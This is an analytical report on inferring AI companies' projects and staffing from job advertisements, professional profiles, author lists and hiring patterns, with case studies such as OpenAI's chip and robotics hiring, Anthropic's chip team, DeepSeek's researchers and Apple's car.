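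Dividing the number of vacancies in each category by the total adjusts for a growing company's tendency to advertise more of every kind of job. However, a category's share also depends on the number of vacancies in the other categories. If a company goes from 30 research vacancies out of 100 to 40 out of 300, its research share falls from 30% to 13% even though it is looking for a third more researchers. An analyst should look at the count and the share together.

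A copy of a careers page also over-represents jobs that take a long time to fill. The number of vacancies open on a given day is roughly the number opened each month multiplied by the number of months each stays open. A company that opens 10 research vacancies a month and takes three months to fill each one has about 30 on its page. If it also opens 20 sales vacancies a month and takes one month to fill each, the page lists about 20 of those. Research makes up 60% of the vacancies on the page but only a third of the new ones. This matters when looking for training efforts because vacancies for scarce specialists may stay open for months. An analyst can avoid the problem by using unique identification numbers to count vacancies as they appear.

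| Source | Best use | Common fault | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company careers page | Exact wording at a known employer | No past vacancies; failed copies | Everything disappears on one day |
| US job boards and datasets | Employers nobody was watching | Duplicates, missing names | Many identical texts; totals above the company's own page |
| Chinese job sites | Domestic Chinese employers | Blocked or partial access | Cut-off text, repeated results |
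| US visa filings | Legal names and work addresses | Renewals and transfers counted as hires | Filings jump at a new address and stop at the old one |

### What Epoch AI found at four developers

In an Epoch AI study, Denain and Hutcheson examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Their study shows what careers pages can reveal about companies that recruit openly. The figures below are for the two companies they cover most fully.

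| Open roles | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 18% | 17% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| Technical help for customers, a year earlier | 11% | 5% |
| Technical help for customers, March 2026 | 17% | 11% |
| Research | 7% | 12% |
| Custom chips | 21 roles | None |
| Coding product | 10 roles (Codex) | 5 roles (Claude Code) |
| Sales to US government bodies | 10 roles | 10 roles |

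Sales had become the largest category at both companies. More than half of the sales jobs were in the United States, and the rest were mainly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Denain and Hutcheson interpret the growth in technical help as a sign that customers struggle to use the products fully. That is possible, but a company with many more customers would also need more people to help them.

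The evidence for new products is stronger because separate advertisements support one another. OpenAI advertised 15 roles for a consumer device. One, for a camera role, mentioned a battery-powered portable product, another involved running AI models on the device, and a third referred to custom chips. Two more, in Singapore, suggested preparations for manufacturing. OpenAI also advertised seven robotics roles. DeepMind advertised nine robotics roles, which pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. It also advertised two roles for glasses that overlay digital images on the wearer's view.

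The study also shows how the companies obtain chips and data. OpenAI's 21 chip roles made up 3% of its vacancies. Anthropic had none, which fits its reliance on outside suppliers, but this was hardly a test because Denain and Hutcheson already knew that it had no chip program of its own. Anthropic was instead recruiting people to oversee outside firms that design and build data centers, and three lawyers to negotiate data center contracts. xAI had 27 roles for people who produce or label training data, work that the other developers tend to outsource or advertise less visibly.

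The low research percentages don't mean the companies had stopped investing in research. If 21 roles were 3% of OpenAI's vacancies, the company had about 700 in total, and the 7% for research was around 50 advertisements. Each could lead to several hires or none.

Denain and Hutcheson caution that job advertisements reveal more about new ventures than existing ones, because platform and infrastructure roles often serve several products. This caveat is especially important for unannounced training efforts, because an engineer who maintains a training cluster works on each model in turn. An advertisement for that job therefore does not reveal that a particular new model is under way. Anthropic was hiring people to build reinforcement-learning environments, and OpenAI was recruiting for a team that trains models with simulators and artificial feedback, but both companies train models continuously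 and would need such staff at any time. The study is good evidence about products at known companies, weaker evidence about the timing of training efforts, and no evidence about covert state projects. Later records are needed to check whether its inferences were correct.

### Do AI advertisements track AI patents?

Comparing job advertisements with patents is one way to test whether the advertisements reflect real technical work. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) makes this comparison for Chinese start-ups that held at least one patent. Across 4,413 observations, each covering one company in one year, those with more AI advertisements had more AI patents. The relationship also held within individual companies over time.

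The relationship was weak, however. On their own, AI advertisements explained about 6% of the variation in AI patents, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.25. News reports explained less (2.5%), as did the companies' own social media articles (0.6%). Company size may account for part of the relationship, because Wang and Wu used counts of advertisements rather than shares. A company that doubles in size is likely to post more advertisements and file more patents of every kind.

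Zeng and colleagues measured AI advertisements as a share of each company's job advertisements, for more than 3,000 Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. The share was higher at companies working in technical fields that Chinese patents often combine with AI. This patent measure describes the field, and the researchers deliberately left out each company's own AI inventions. Their main comparison was between companies because the measure changed little within any one of them. The result suggests that AI advertisements help to identify which companies work in fields close to AI, but not when one of them starts a new project.

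Chen and colleagues studied how companies with AI patents write their job advertisements. Those with more patents named slightly more skills (about 3% more for an additional 150 patents), used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with" and described the same occupation more consistently. If this pattern holds more widely, companies with real AI expertise write advertisements that are a little easier to interpret.

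Patent applications become public, so a company that wants to keep a method secret may avoid filing one. All three studies therefore show how well advertisements track work that companies were willing to disclose, and the relationship could be weaker for undisclosed AI projects. The studies also cover years before the current generation of language models.

### When recruitment runs ahead of the work

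A ghost advertisement advertises a job that the employer does not currently intend to fill. Employers may leave one up to collect applications for later, or forget to remove it. Outsiders cannot measure the share of ghosts from advertisements alone, because a ghost looks the same as an advertisement for a real vacancy that has attracted no suitable applicants. Long-running advertisements are suspicious, but an employer might spend a year looking for the specialists it needs to train an AI model.

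Ghost advertisements distort counts more than shares. If a fifth of the advertisements in every category are ghosts, the total is too high but the research share is correct. The share is wrong when ghosts are concentrated in one category, as they could be if a laboratory keeps a permanent listing for exceptional researchers. To check whether an advertisement is genuine, an analyst can look for a later visa filing or a new employee's profile that matches it. If a role has been open for a year and neither has appeared, the analyst should give the advertisement little weight.

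Mindrift shows that a company can recruit far more people than it has work for. It advertised hundreds of roles a day on LinkedIn for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers", but most of the workers the reporters interviewed had waited months for a first task. Mindrift paid for each task completed accurately, so people without tasks earned nothing. GIJN calls this practice "labor hedging". Keeping a large pool of people ready let the company show potential clients that it could start a big job quickly.

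Mindrift did accept people onto its platform, so these were not quite ghost advertisements. The company was displaying its capacity to clients, not trying to mislead analysts. But someone who counted the postings could easily have concluded that an AI developer had begun a huge data-labeling effort for a new model. The reporters avoided this mistake by interviewing workers as well as counting advertisements. Their interviews were not a random sample, and a daily record could not show exactly how long each posting stayed up, so they based their conclusion on the overall volume and repetition.

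How much an employer must spend to follow through on an advertisement helps show whether an undisclosed project is behind it. A company that pays only for completed tasks loses almost nothing by recruiting too many people. Advertising for a cluster engineer at $350,000 a year is also cheap, but the company then has to interview candidates and pay the person it hires, so it has less reason to recruit without a real need.

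### Reading one advertisement line by line

The following advertisement is invented. The employer, Tallow Creek Compute LLC of Reno, Nevada, does not exist.

| Line | What is stated | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tallow Creek Compute LLC, Reno" | A legal name and a place | A computing business, perhaps a subsidiary | Who owns it, and where the chips are |
| "Senior Engineer, Training Reliability" | A senior technical job | Somebody runs long training jobs | What kind of model, and whose |
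| "Join a new team of twelve" | A team size | Recent expansion | Whether the twelve already work there |
| "Support jobs on 8,000 AI chips" | The scale of the work | Access to a large cluster | Whether it is owned, rented, planned or a customer's |
| "Experience restarting distributed training after failures" | A required skill | Large-scale training, past or planned | Whether a training run has begun |
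| "US citizens only" | A hiring restriction | A government customer or controlled technology | Which, if either |
| "We are building the future of intelligence" | Nothing definite | Almost nothing | Everything about the project |
| "Salary $310,000 to $380,000" | A pay range | The employer wants an experienced person | Whether it will hire anyone |
| "Posted March 3, reposted June 2" | Two dates | A vacancy that is hard to fill, or a second opening | Whether it is a ghost advertisement |

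The strongest evidence in the advertisement is the number of chips and the experience with failures, which together make it likely that the job involves large-scale training. The slogan is uninformative. The restriction to citizens is more useful, but it also means there will be no H-1B filing, which is one of the usual ways to confirm a hire.

The best innocent explanation is that Tallow Creek rents computing power to other companies and needs an engineer to help its customers, in which case any project would belong to somebody else. To test this, the analyst would look up the owner in the Nevada company register and search for the employer's other vacancies. A cloud company also needs account managers and customer support, while a developer training its own model needs people to filter text and build reinforcement-learning environments. If the owner is an established AI developer, the vacancy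 may be part of its ordinary hiring. An unannounced training effort becomes a serious possibility if the owner has no known AI business and advertisements for data work appear at the same address.

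## Estimating headcount and tracking staff movements

If the fictional Tallow Creek really had a team of twelve, some of them would probably have LinkedIn profiles that named the company, the month they joined it and their previous employers. An analyst can combine such profiles into headcount data, which estimate how many people work at an organization and in what roles, or use them to follow individuals from one employer to the next.

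### From profiles to a headcount

The first task is to match employers' names, since three colleagues might list their employer as "DeepMind", "Google DeepMind" and "Google". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs, which links each employer to its ultimate parent. All three colleagues would count as employees of Alphabet, which owns Google. This works well for comparing large companies but poorly for finding an undisclosed AI project. Staff at a laboratory in an obscure subsidiary are counted in the parent's total, and someone who transfers there from the parent doesn't appear to have moved.

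The next task is to decide who works on AI. Li and colleagues translated foreign job titles and descriptions into English and searched them for 213 terms. They counted a job as AI work if it matched at least one term and as other work if it matched none or had no usable text. This method undercounts AI staff who have short profiles or vague titles such as "member of technical staff", which AI companies give to people who do very different jobs.

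Schons and colleagues estimated that 403 consultancies employed 1,121 machine-learning specialists. To test their classification against human judgment, they had two reviewers independently rate 585 profiles, of which 153 qualified as specialists. One of their keyword filters found only about 30% of the specialists, though it wrongly accepted just 2% or so of the others. It relied on words that were statistically more common in one group, so "doctor" counted in a person's favor and "today" counted against. The most sensitive language model found about 76% of the specialists but wrongly accepted about 12% of the others. A combination of three filters and three language models found 79% of the specialists and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others.

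Because specialists are rare, false matches could easily outnumber them. To limit this, the researchers assumed in advance what share of staff were specialists, averaging 10% at companies with fewer than 100 people, 1% at those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1% at those with more than 10,000. If the combination is treated as a single test, a person who passes it at one of the smallest companies has about a 54% chance of being a specialist. The chance falls to about 10% at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 people and 1% at the largest.

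These assumptions suit consultancies but fail for AI developers. The method gave an estimate of 9 specialists among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which the researchers acknowledge is implausible. They had not run the language models on Anthropic's profiles, so the estimate was based on keywords and the assumed 1%. The estimate for OpenAI was only 96, even though they did run the models there. OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5, about five times as many, and the study's narrow definition of a specialist probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

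This weakness matters when looking for undisclosed projects at known companies, because the method assumes that a large company has few AI researchers and so underestimates most severely at one that has quietly recruited many. An analyst should look at the raw matches as well as the adjusted estimate. At OpenAI, the six filters and models had each accepted between 175 and 845 people.

### Correcting for missing people and late updates

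Schons and colleagues cite comparisons in which LinkedIn profile data matched the overall patterns in official statistics well but represented countries, age groups and industries unevenly. They also searched for companies only in English and expect that they missed many outside the West.

An analyst who knows what share of people in each occupation have LinkedIn profiles can correct a headcount by dividing the number of profiles by that share. If 90% of a country's software engineers have a profile but only 30% of its electricians do, a company with 90 engineers and 30 electricians on LinkedIn probably employs about 100 of each. Without the correction, it would look like a software business with a small maintenance crew, when it may be building a data center. The coverage rates can come from labor surveys or from companies that publish their own staff numbers. But national rates are only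 a rough guide to one employer, particularly a secretive one.

Late updates are a greater problem because they affect the most recent months, which matter most to someone looking for a new project. Revelio's records run to 2024, but Li and colleagues stopped their analysis at 2022 because coverage of job moves was worse after that. They don't explain the decline, but a likely cause is that some people hadn't yet updated their profiles. A company can therefore seem to have stopped hiring when its new recruits just haven't listed their jobs yet.

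Analysts can estimate the delay from saved copies of the data. Suppose that in previous years only 40% of a company's recruits appeared within three months of starting. If 12 recruits from the latest quarter have appeared so far, the company probably hired about 30. This assumes that new recruits update their profiles as quickly as earlier ones did, which may not be true if the employer has begun asking staff to stay silent. People who leave without a new job often do not update their profiles, so headcount estimates for shrinking organizations tend to be too high.

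### Estimating how many people are on no list

An analyst with two incomplete lists can estimate how many people are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that an analyst finds 120 profiles of technical staff at an AI company and 80 staff members among the authors of its papers, and that 48 people appear in both lists. Since 48 of the 80 authors have profiles, profiles seem to cover 60% of the staff. If 120 people are 60% of the staff, the total is 200:

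120 × 80 / 48 = 200

The lists contain 152 different people, because adding 120 and 80 counts the overlap twice. The estimate implies that another 48 people are on neither list. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 172 to 226 for the total headcount.

The calculation assumes that people with profiles are no more or less likely than their colleagues to be authors. In practice, some people are more visible than others. Suppose the company has 100 open employees, of whom 90% have profiles and 70% are authors, and 100 quiet ones, of whom 30% have profiles and 10% are authors. There would still be 120 profiles and 80 authors, but the expected overlap would be 66 people (63 open and 3 quiet). The estimate would then be 120 × 80 / 66, or about 145, although the true number is 200. Adding a secret team of 100 who kept no profiles and published nothing would not change the estimate, because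 they would appear on neither list.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the analyst misses 8 of the 48 shared names, perhaps because people spell their names differently in English, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 240. Authors who have left the company also raise the estimate, because they remain on its papers but not among its current profiles. So does including salespeople, who often have profiles but rarely write papers. A third list, such as inventors on patents, provides a partial check. If different pairs of lists give very different totals, at least one assumption is wrong.

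Capture-recapture is most useful for known companies that publish research. For an unannounced training effort, it can estimate the pool of technical staff but not how many of them have moved to the new model. It can't produce an estimate for a covert state project whose staff keep no profiles and publish nothing, because both of the lists it compares are empty.

### What staff movements add

A company's headcount can stay the same while it replaces web developers with people who train large models. Staff movements reveal this change, but analysts need to know how much movement is normal.

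Li and colleagues provide a baseline for staff movements between companies listed on stock exchanges in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They recorded a move whenever someone's consecutive jobs were at different parent companies. In 2022 the top tenth of recruiting companies received 73% of people leaving AI jobs for another company in the sample, up from 56% in 2010. The researchers also ranked companies by how many people they attracted from other well-connected companies. On this measure, an average of 27% of the top tenth for AI staff in the United States dropped out of that group each year, compared with less than 10% for other staff. In Southeast Asia the figures were 68% and 20%. A sudden rise in a company's AI recruitment is therefore fairly common.

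Such a rise tends to precede wider growth. The study compared 139 companies that had climbed the ranking sharply with similar companies that had not. The climbers' AI workforces grew more over the following years, and research spending rose at those that reported it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better business prospects could have caused both the recruitment and the growth. The study is also weaker evidence about secret projects than about normal recruitment, because its sample leaves out unlisted companies and moves between the three regions. It would miss a researcher who left Google for a private start-up or a laboratory in China.

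Three patterns in individual movements attract analysts' attention, and all of them have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Why it might indicate a project | Innocent explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several specialists leave different employers within weeks | A new employer is assembling a team | Many companies pay bonuses or release shares at the same time of year | Do they go to the same place? |
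| Several specialists join an obscure firm | The firm is a front or a new laboratory | A former colleague has founded an ordinary start-up, or a known company has changed its name | Who owns and funds the firm? |
| Profiles go blank | The employer wants silence | People tire of recruiters or want privacy, or the data supplier has lost access | Do unrelated people's profiles vanish on the same day? |

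Departures alone are weak evidence because specialists change jobs often. If a field has 2,000 specialists and a fifth of them move each year, about 31 will leave their jobs in any four weeks. Five of them joining the same unknown firm is stronger evidence, especially if their skills are complementary. Five experts in chip-level programming could be starting a consultancy, but a group that covers several of the skills specific to large-scale training looks more like the staff of a training effort.

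A blank profile is hardest to interpret because the analyst sees only that information has disappeared. Some LinkedIn members list their employer as a "stealth start-up", which may be a real company that hasn't announced its product, but people between jobs can also use the phrase.

### Scientists who left Los Alamos for China

A study of nuclear and aerospace scientists shows what staff movements can reveal about state research. In 2017 the *South China Morning Post* reported that many scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear warheads, had returned to China and that some were working on weapons. The newspaper said they were called the "Los Alamos Club" but did not identify them. Greg Levesque, the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence gathered from open sources, told Federal News Network that this omission prompted the company's own investigation.

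Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. Chinese government talent programs, which offer money and posts to scientists who return, had selected 13 of the 15 permanent staff.

At least 15 of the returnees worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, which opened only in 2010. This resembles the second pattern in the table, but it has a partly innocent explanation. The university's president from 2015 to 2020 had spent the 1990s at Los Alamos and recruited people he knew, and the city government wanted to turn the university into "China's Stanford". However, some of the returnees did work that had military applications, so a personal network and a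 state program may both have contributed to the cluster.

The total of 162 is not a count of weapons scientists. Strider linked at least seven of these people to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons and at least 13 to other defense organizations or research they sponsored. Even if these groups don't overlap, they make up only about an eighth of the total, though both figures are minimums and Strider describes other military work. Strider also doesn't compare the 162 with Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States or returned from other laboratories. It had a commercial interest in finding a threat, but said it was not suggesting that anyone had acted illegally.

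In 2017, the Chinese version of an online advertisement for a postdoctoral job at Los Alamos sought people from a Chinese state scholarship program. The English version did not mention the program, so an analyst who read only English would have missed it. In October 2018, information about China's main talent program began to disappear from Chinese sources, probably because of American scrutiny. Strider found fewer recruits after that, but it could not tell whether recruitment had fallen or become harder to see.

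Later American inquiries have mostly measured continuing contact between American and Chinese scientists. The House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* examines research papers that Energy Department scientists wrote with Chinese institutions. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that the department funded more than 4,300 joint papers between June 2023 and June 2025, about half of them with Chinese authors linked to military or industrial bodies. In June 2026 a letter published by Senator Lee's office (2026) cited about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals to the national laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures don't update or confirm Strider's count of people who moved.

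The Los Alamos case is encouraging for analysts because public records exposed links to military research that China had reason to keep quiet. But Strider began with a news report that the group existed and looked back over more than thirty years. Finding a covert state project in its first months without such a tip would be much harder.

### Tracking researchers in China

LinkedIn's withdrawal from mainland China made its profiles less useful, as well as its job listings, because people there who still use it are likely to have studied abroad or to deal with foreign companies. Maimai, a Chinese professional network, covers more people in China but is difficult to search from abroad. Analysts often use research papers, patents, university web pages and award announcements instead.

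Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the names of 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalog of academic publications. They found records for 211 people and affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 had held an American affiliation at some point. The findings suggested that China could train researchers for a leading AI company largely on its own.

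A follow-up by Stanford's Hoover Institution in June 2026 covered seven papers and 356 people. It similarly found that 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations had worked or studied only in China. The group credited on every paper still numbered 31, which suggests a stable core, although papers may credit people who have since left.

The larger sample was less complete, however. About 10% of the people in the first study had no known affiliation, compared with about 24% in the second. Those without one are probably younger. In 2025, the ten people who had OpenAlex records but no affiliation had published an average of 4.4 works, compared with 61 for everyone with a record. New graduates with no publications abroad may be overrepresented in this group, so the true share of people trained only in China may be higher.

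Author records for people with similar names also get mixed up, which is common when Chinese names are written in the Latin alphabet. According to Zegart and Johnston, 15 DeepSeek researchers had current American affiliations, at places including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It is more likely that OpenAlex combined the records of different people than that someone who had just built a Chinese language model worked at an American children's hospital.

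Wrongly assigned papers could affect the studies' conclusions. Of the 49 researchers with American experience, 31 had it for only one year, and a single misassigned paper could produce such a record. Both studies also found that people with American affiliations had more citations than their colleagues. Combining two people's papers would add both citations and affiliations, so the error could account for part of the difference. The 2026 update also gives the core group's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the original paper gives 501, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

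Author lists also appear late. DeepSeek's were published with its papers, after the training runs the papers described. Its first paper listed 53 people in business, data labeling and other support roles who were not credited as authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers, so a count of the first paper's authors would have missed people already working on the project. The DeepSeek studies are good evidence about the kind of people a known company employs, but they could not have revealed an unannounced training effort while it was under way.

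### Legal limits on collecting profiles

Anyone may read a public profile, but copying thousands of them automatically (scraping) can lead to a lawsuit. The best-known American case concerned hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn tried to block it, and hiQ sued.

The courts initially favored hiQ. According to National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*, a federal court granted it a preliminary injunction in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2019. The main dispute was over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". The appeals court thought the ban probably did not cover pages that anyone could open without a password. In 2021, the Supreme Court set the decision aside and sent the case back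 to the appeals court, which again sided with hiQ in 2022.

But in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which bans scraping and fake profiles. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, presents this as a clear win for LinkedIn on the contract claim. Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022) calls the ruling mixed because the judge left key issues undecided. The parties settled the following month. Under the terms described in Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), hiQ had to delete all its LinkedIn profile data and could not use any of it without permission. The settlement set no binding precedent.

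LinkedIn has continued to sue companies that supply such data. Proxycurl shut down in July 2025 instead of fighting its case, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter*. In October LinkedIn sued ProAPIs, which it accused of using millions of fake accounts and charging customers up to $15,000 a month, The Record's *LinkedIn sues software company allegedly scraping data from millions of profiles* reports. The two companies agreed in principle to settle in February 2026 but did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026).

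LinkedIn told DIGIT in 2025 that all its lawsuits against scrapers had ended in judgments prohibiting scraping. That is a strong warning to small companies, but it doesn't settle the law, because defendants who shut down or settle never test their arguments at trial. The legal risk is higher for people who log in, because they have accepted the user agreement, and higher still for those who use fake accounts.

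These cases affect the quality of headcount data as well as their legality. When a supplier closes or loses access, thousands of profiles can stop updating at once, which can look like a hiring freeze, just as a failed copy of a careers page can. Researchers can avoid scraping by using LinkedIn's own search tools, as Schons and colleagues did for part of their study, but those tools round large counts and don't let users analyze full profiles in bulk. For full profiles, Schons and colleagues used Bright Data, a commercial supplier whose copies were sometimes out of date. Li and colleagues had access to Revelio's records through a university subscription. Even when researchers buy data, the supplier may have collected them unlawfully.

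Other countries' privacy laws may impose further limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal information even if the person has made it public, so an analyst who compiles files on European researchers needs a lawful basis and may have to notify them. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have disclosed themselves, but requires their consent if the use would significantly affect them. Records of research papers are easier to obtain legally because OpenAlex offers its catalog for free reuse, but a list of named scientists and their movements is still personal data.

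## Checking past readings against what was later confirmed

Analysts can judge how far to trust readings of hiring data by comparing past readings with what later became public. They can use hiring data to infer whether a project exists, what it is for, and whether it will succeed. A reading may be right about one of these and wrong about another, so each inference needs its own check. The lead time, the interval between a reading and its confirmation, counts as early warning only if the project wasn't already public when the analyst read the job postings.

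### Epoch AI's readings of March 2026

OpenAI's chip program has the clearest outcome of the projects that Denain and Hutcheson identified in early March 2026. They counted 21 vacancies for it. On June 24, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and reported that samples were already working in its laboratory. The program was already public when they counted the vacancies, because OpenAI (2025) had announced in October that it would design its own chips and develop the systems with the semiconductor company Broadcom.

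Many of the vacancies may not have been for Jalapeño. Factories usually take a few months to produce the first samples of a finished design, so OpenAI had probably completed most of the design work by March. The company plans several generations of chips, and the new recruits may have joined in time for the next one.

OpenAI has not yet officially confirmed the details of its consumer device. Bloomberg in July described a speaker with the camera and battery that Denain and Hutcheson expected, but the AI chip they also expected remains unconfirmed. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the speaker has moving parts that give users a sense that it is alive. Denain and Hutcheson had found no hint of these parts in the job advertisements.

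The advertisements were no better as a guide to timing. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in January that the company would unveil the device in the second half of 2026, while a press report relayed by MacRumors in February put the launch in February 2027 at the earliest. The two Singapore jobs that hinted at manufacturing fit both dates. In November, Life.ru's *Соавтор iPhone рассказал, зачем OpenAI собственный гаджет с ИИ* reported that the final appearance and specifications were still undisclosed. Tony Fadell, who created the iPod, suggested at the time a pendant, a pen or a speaker.

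OpenAI's robotics hiring is a better test of whether job advertisements can reveal a project's purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*, the company advertised in January 2025 for a sensor engineer, a mechanical engineer and a project manager for a new robotics team. OpenAI openly mentioned robots in the advertisements but did not specify what kind.

In September 2025, WIRED inferred from further job advertisements and hires that OpenAI was probably working on humanoid robots. The new team would train robots through simulation and remote control, and one recruit had worked on tests for humanoid household robots, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*. *OpenAI Returns to Robotics Research* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to comment. Eleven months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman,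 said the company would "definitely" make humanoids, as Mossalgue reports in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*.

The press reported more details before Altman confirmed the plan. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI was asking American manufacturers to supply parts, including motors. The same month, TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) relayed unnamed sources' account of a laboratory that had opened in February 2025. According to that account, the laboratory had about 100 people collecting data and was teaching a robotic arm household tasks. WIRED's reading preceded the first of these reports by about four months, while Denain and Hutcheson's came after both.

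Denain and Hutcheson also thought that robot production was scaling up, but later evidence has not supported this. After Altman's statement, OpenAI had still disclosed no prototype, production target or manufacturing partner, according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. The recruit's background in household robots was also a poor guide to the planned first use, because Altman wants robots to help build infrastructure before they enter homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The hiring also doesn't show that the project will succeed, since OpenAI closed an earlier robotics program in about 2020.

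Denain and Hutcheson inferred from nine vacancies that Google DeepMind was building a humanoid with dexterous hands. They seem to have identified the right skills but the wrong product. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented DeepMind models that can make a humanoid walk, crouch and tie knots with a five-fingered hand. But the humanoid was Apollo 2, which belongs to DeepMind's partner Apptronik. Boston Dynamics (2026) had announced a similar partnership in January for its Atlas robot.

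DeepMind could still be developing a robot body in secret. It has hired Aaron Saunders, the former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics. An analyst could look for jobs that only a company designing its own hardware would need. Forbes found 19 robotics vacancies at OpenAI, four of them for actuators, the motor and gear assemblies that move a robot's joints. Humanoid.guide points out that installing software on another company's robot would not require so much hardware work.

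DeepMind's two vacancies for work on glasses revealed very little, because Google had already demonstrated glasses with its Gemini assistant in May 2025. That demonstration included voice control, the main feature Denain and Hutcheson inferred.

All these projects were at least partly public by March 2026. The outcomes suggest that job advertisements from companies that recruit openly can describe known projects fairly accurately, but they don't show that reading advertisements would uncover an unknown project.

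### The missing chip jobs at Anthropic

Five months after Denain and Hutcheson found no chip vacancies at Anthropic, the company confirmed that it was building a chip team.

The absence was probably a true negative when they observed it. On April 9, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was exploring the idea but might still decide only to buy chips. One source said the company had not yet formed a dedicated team. Anthropic may already have been discussing the idea in March, but it could do so without posting a job.

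The next signs were a staff move and another leak. In June, Clive Chan, who says he was the second hardware employee in OpenAI's chip program, announced that he was joining Anthropic (The Decoder, *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*). In July, Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people who said early work had begun.

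Anthropic confirmed on August 5 that it had a chip-design team. Press reports of its advertisement for engineers who had "shipped silicon" appeared at the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The advertisement therefore gave outsiders little or no warning. Chan's move to Anthropic gave about two months' warning, but it was easier to interpret because Reuters had already reported that the company was considering a chip. Without that report, he could have been joining to help Anthropic use other firms' hardware.

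A conclusion drawn from a lack of vacancies can be accurate and still go out of date within weeks. The lack of chip vacancies in March showed that Anthropic was probably not recruiting a chip team then, but not that the company had ruled one out. It is still unknown whether the project will succeed. Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude* notes that Anthropic gave no timeline and did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself.

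### Apple's car

Recruitment helped expose Apple's car project. In February 2015, the Financial Times reported that Apple was hiring car-industry specialists for a secret laboratory, and the Wall Street Journal reported that several hundred people were working on an electric car under the code name Titan. Apple's recruits included Johann Jungwirth, who had led Mercedes-Benz's research in North America. That month the battery maker A123 Systems also sued Apple for allegedly poaching its engineers.

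The newspapers relied on insiders as well as hiring evidence, so their reports can't be credited to recruitment data alone. But Apple had hired battery specialists and a car-industry research chief. Those hires were hard to explain if Apple wanted only to improve the software that connects an iPhone to a car, so a larger project was more likely.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, confirmed in June 2017, 28 months after the first reports, that the company was working on autonomous systems, including for cars. According to a 2018 criminal complaint against a former employee, about 5,000 Apple staff had been told about the project.

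The reports were much less useful as a forecast. In February 2015 Bloomberg's sources said Apple hoped to start production as early as 2020. Apple changed its plans several times, told staff in February 2024 that it was ending the project, and never unveiled a car. The early reading was right that the project existed and broadly right about its purpose, but a large recruitment drive could not show whether managers would keep funding it.

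### Russian commenters and American spies

In 2013, job advertisements led Russian reporters to the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, an organization that political operatives had reason to hide. The agency was looking for people to write comments online. A reporter from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta visited the office as an applicant and learned that staff were paid to write political comments while posing as ordinary internet users.

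The advertisement gave the address, and the visit revealed what the work was for. Such a visit is harder at an AI laboratory, where a reporter would need to pass for a specialist, and it may be illegal or breach an agreement. Interviews can also expose the secrets of a candidate's current employer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI asked Apple staff about secret projects in interviews and told them to bring prototypes. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

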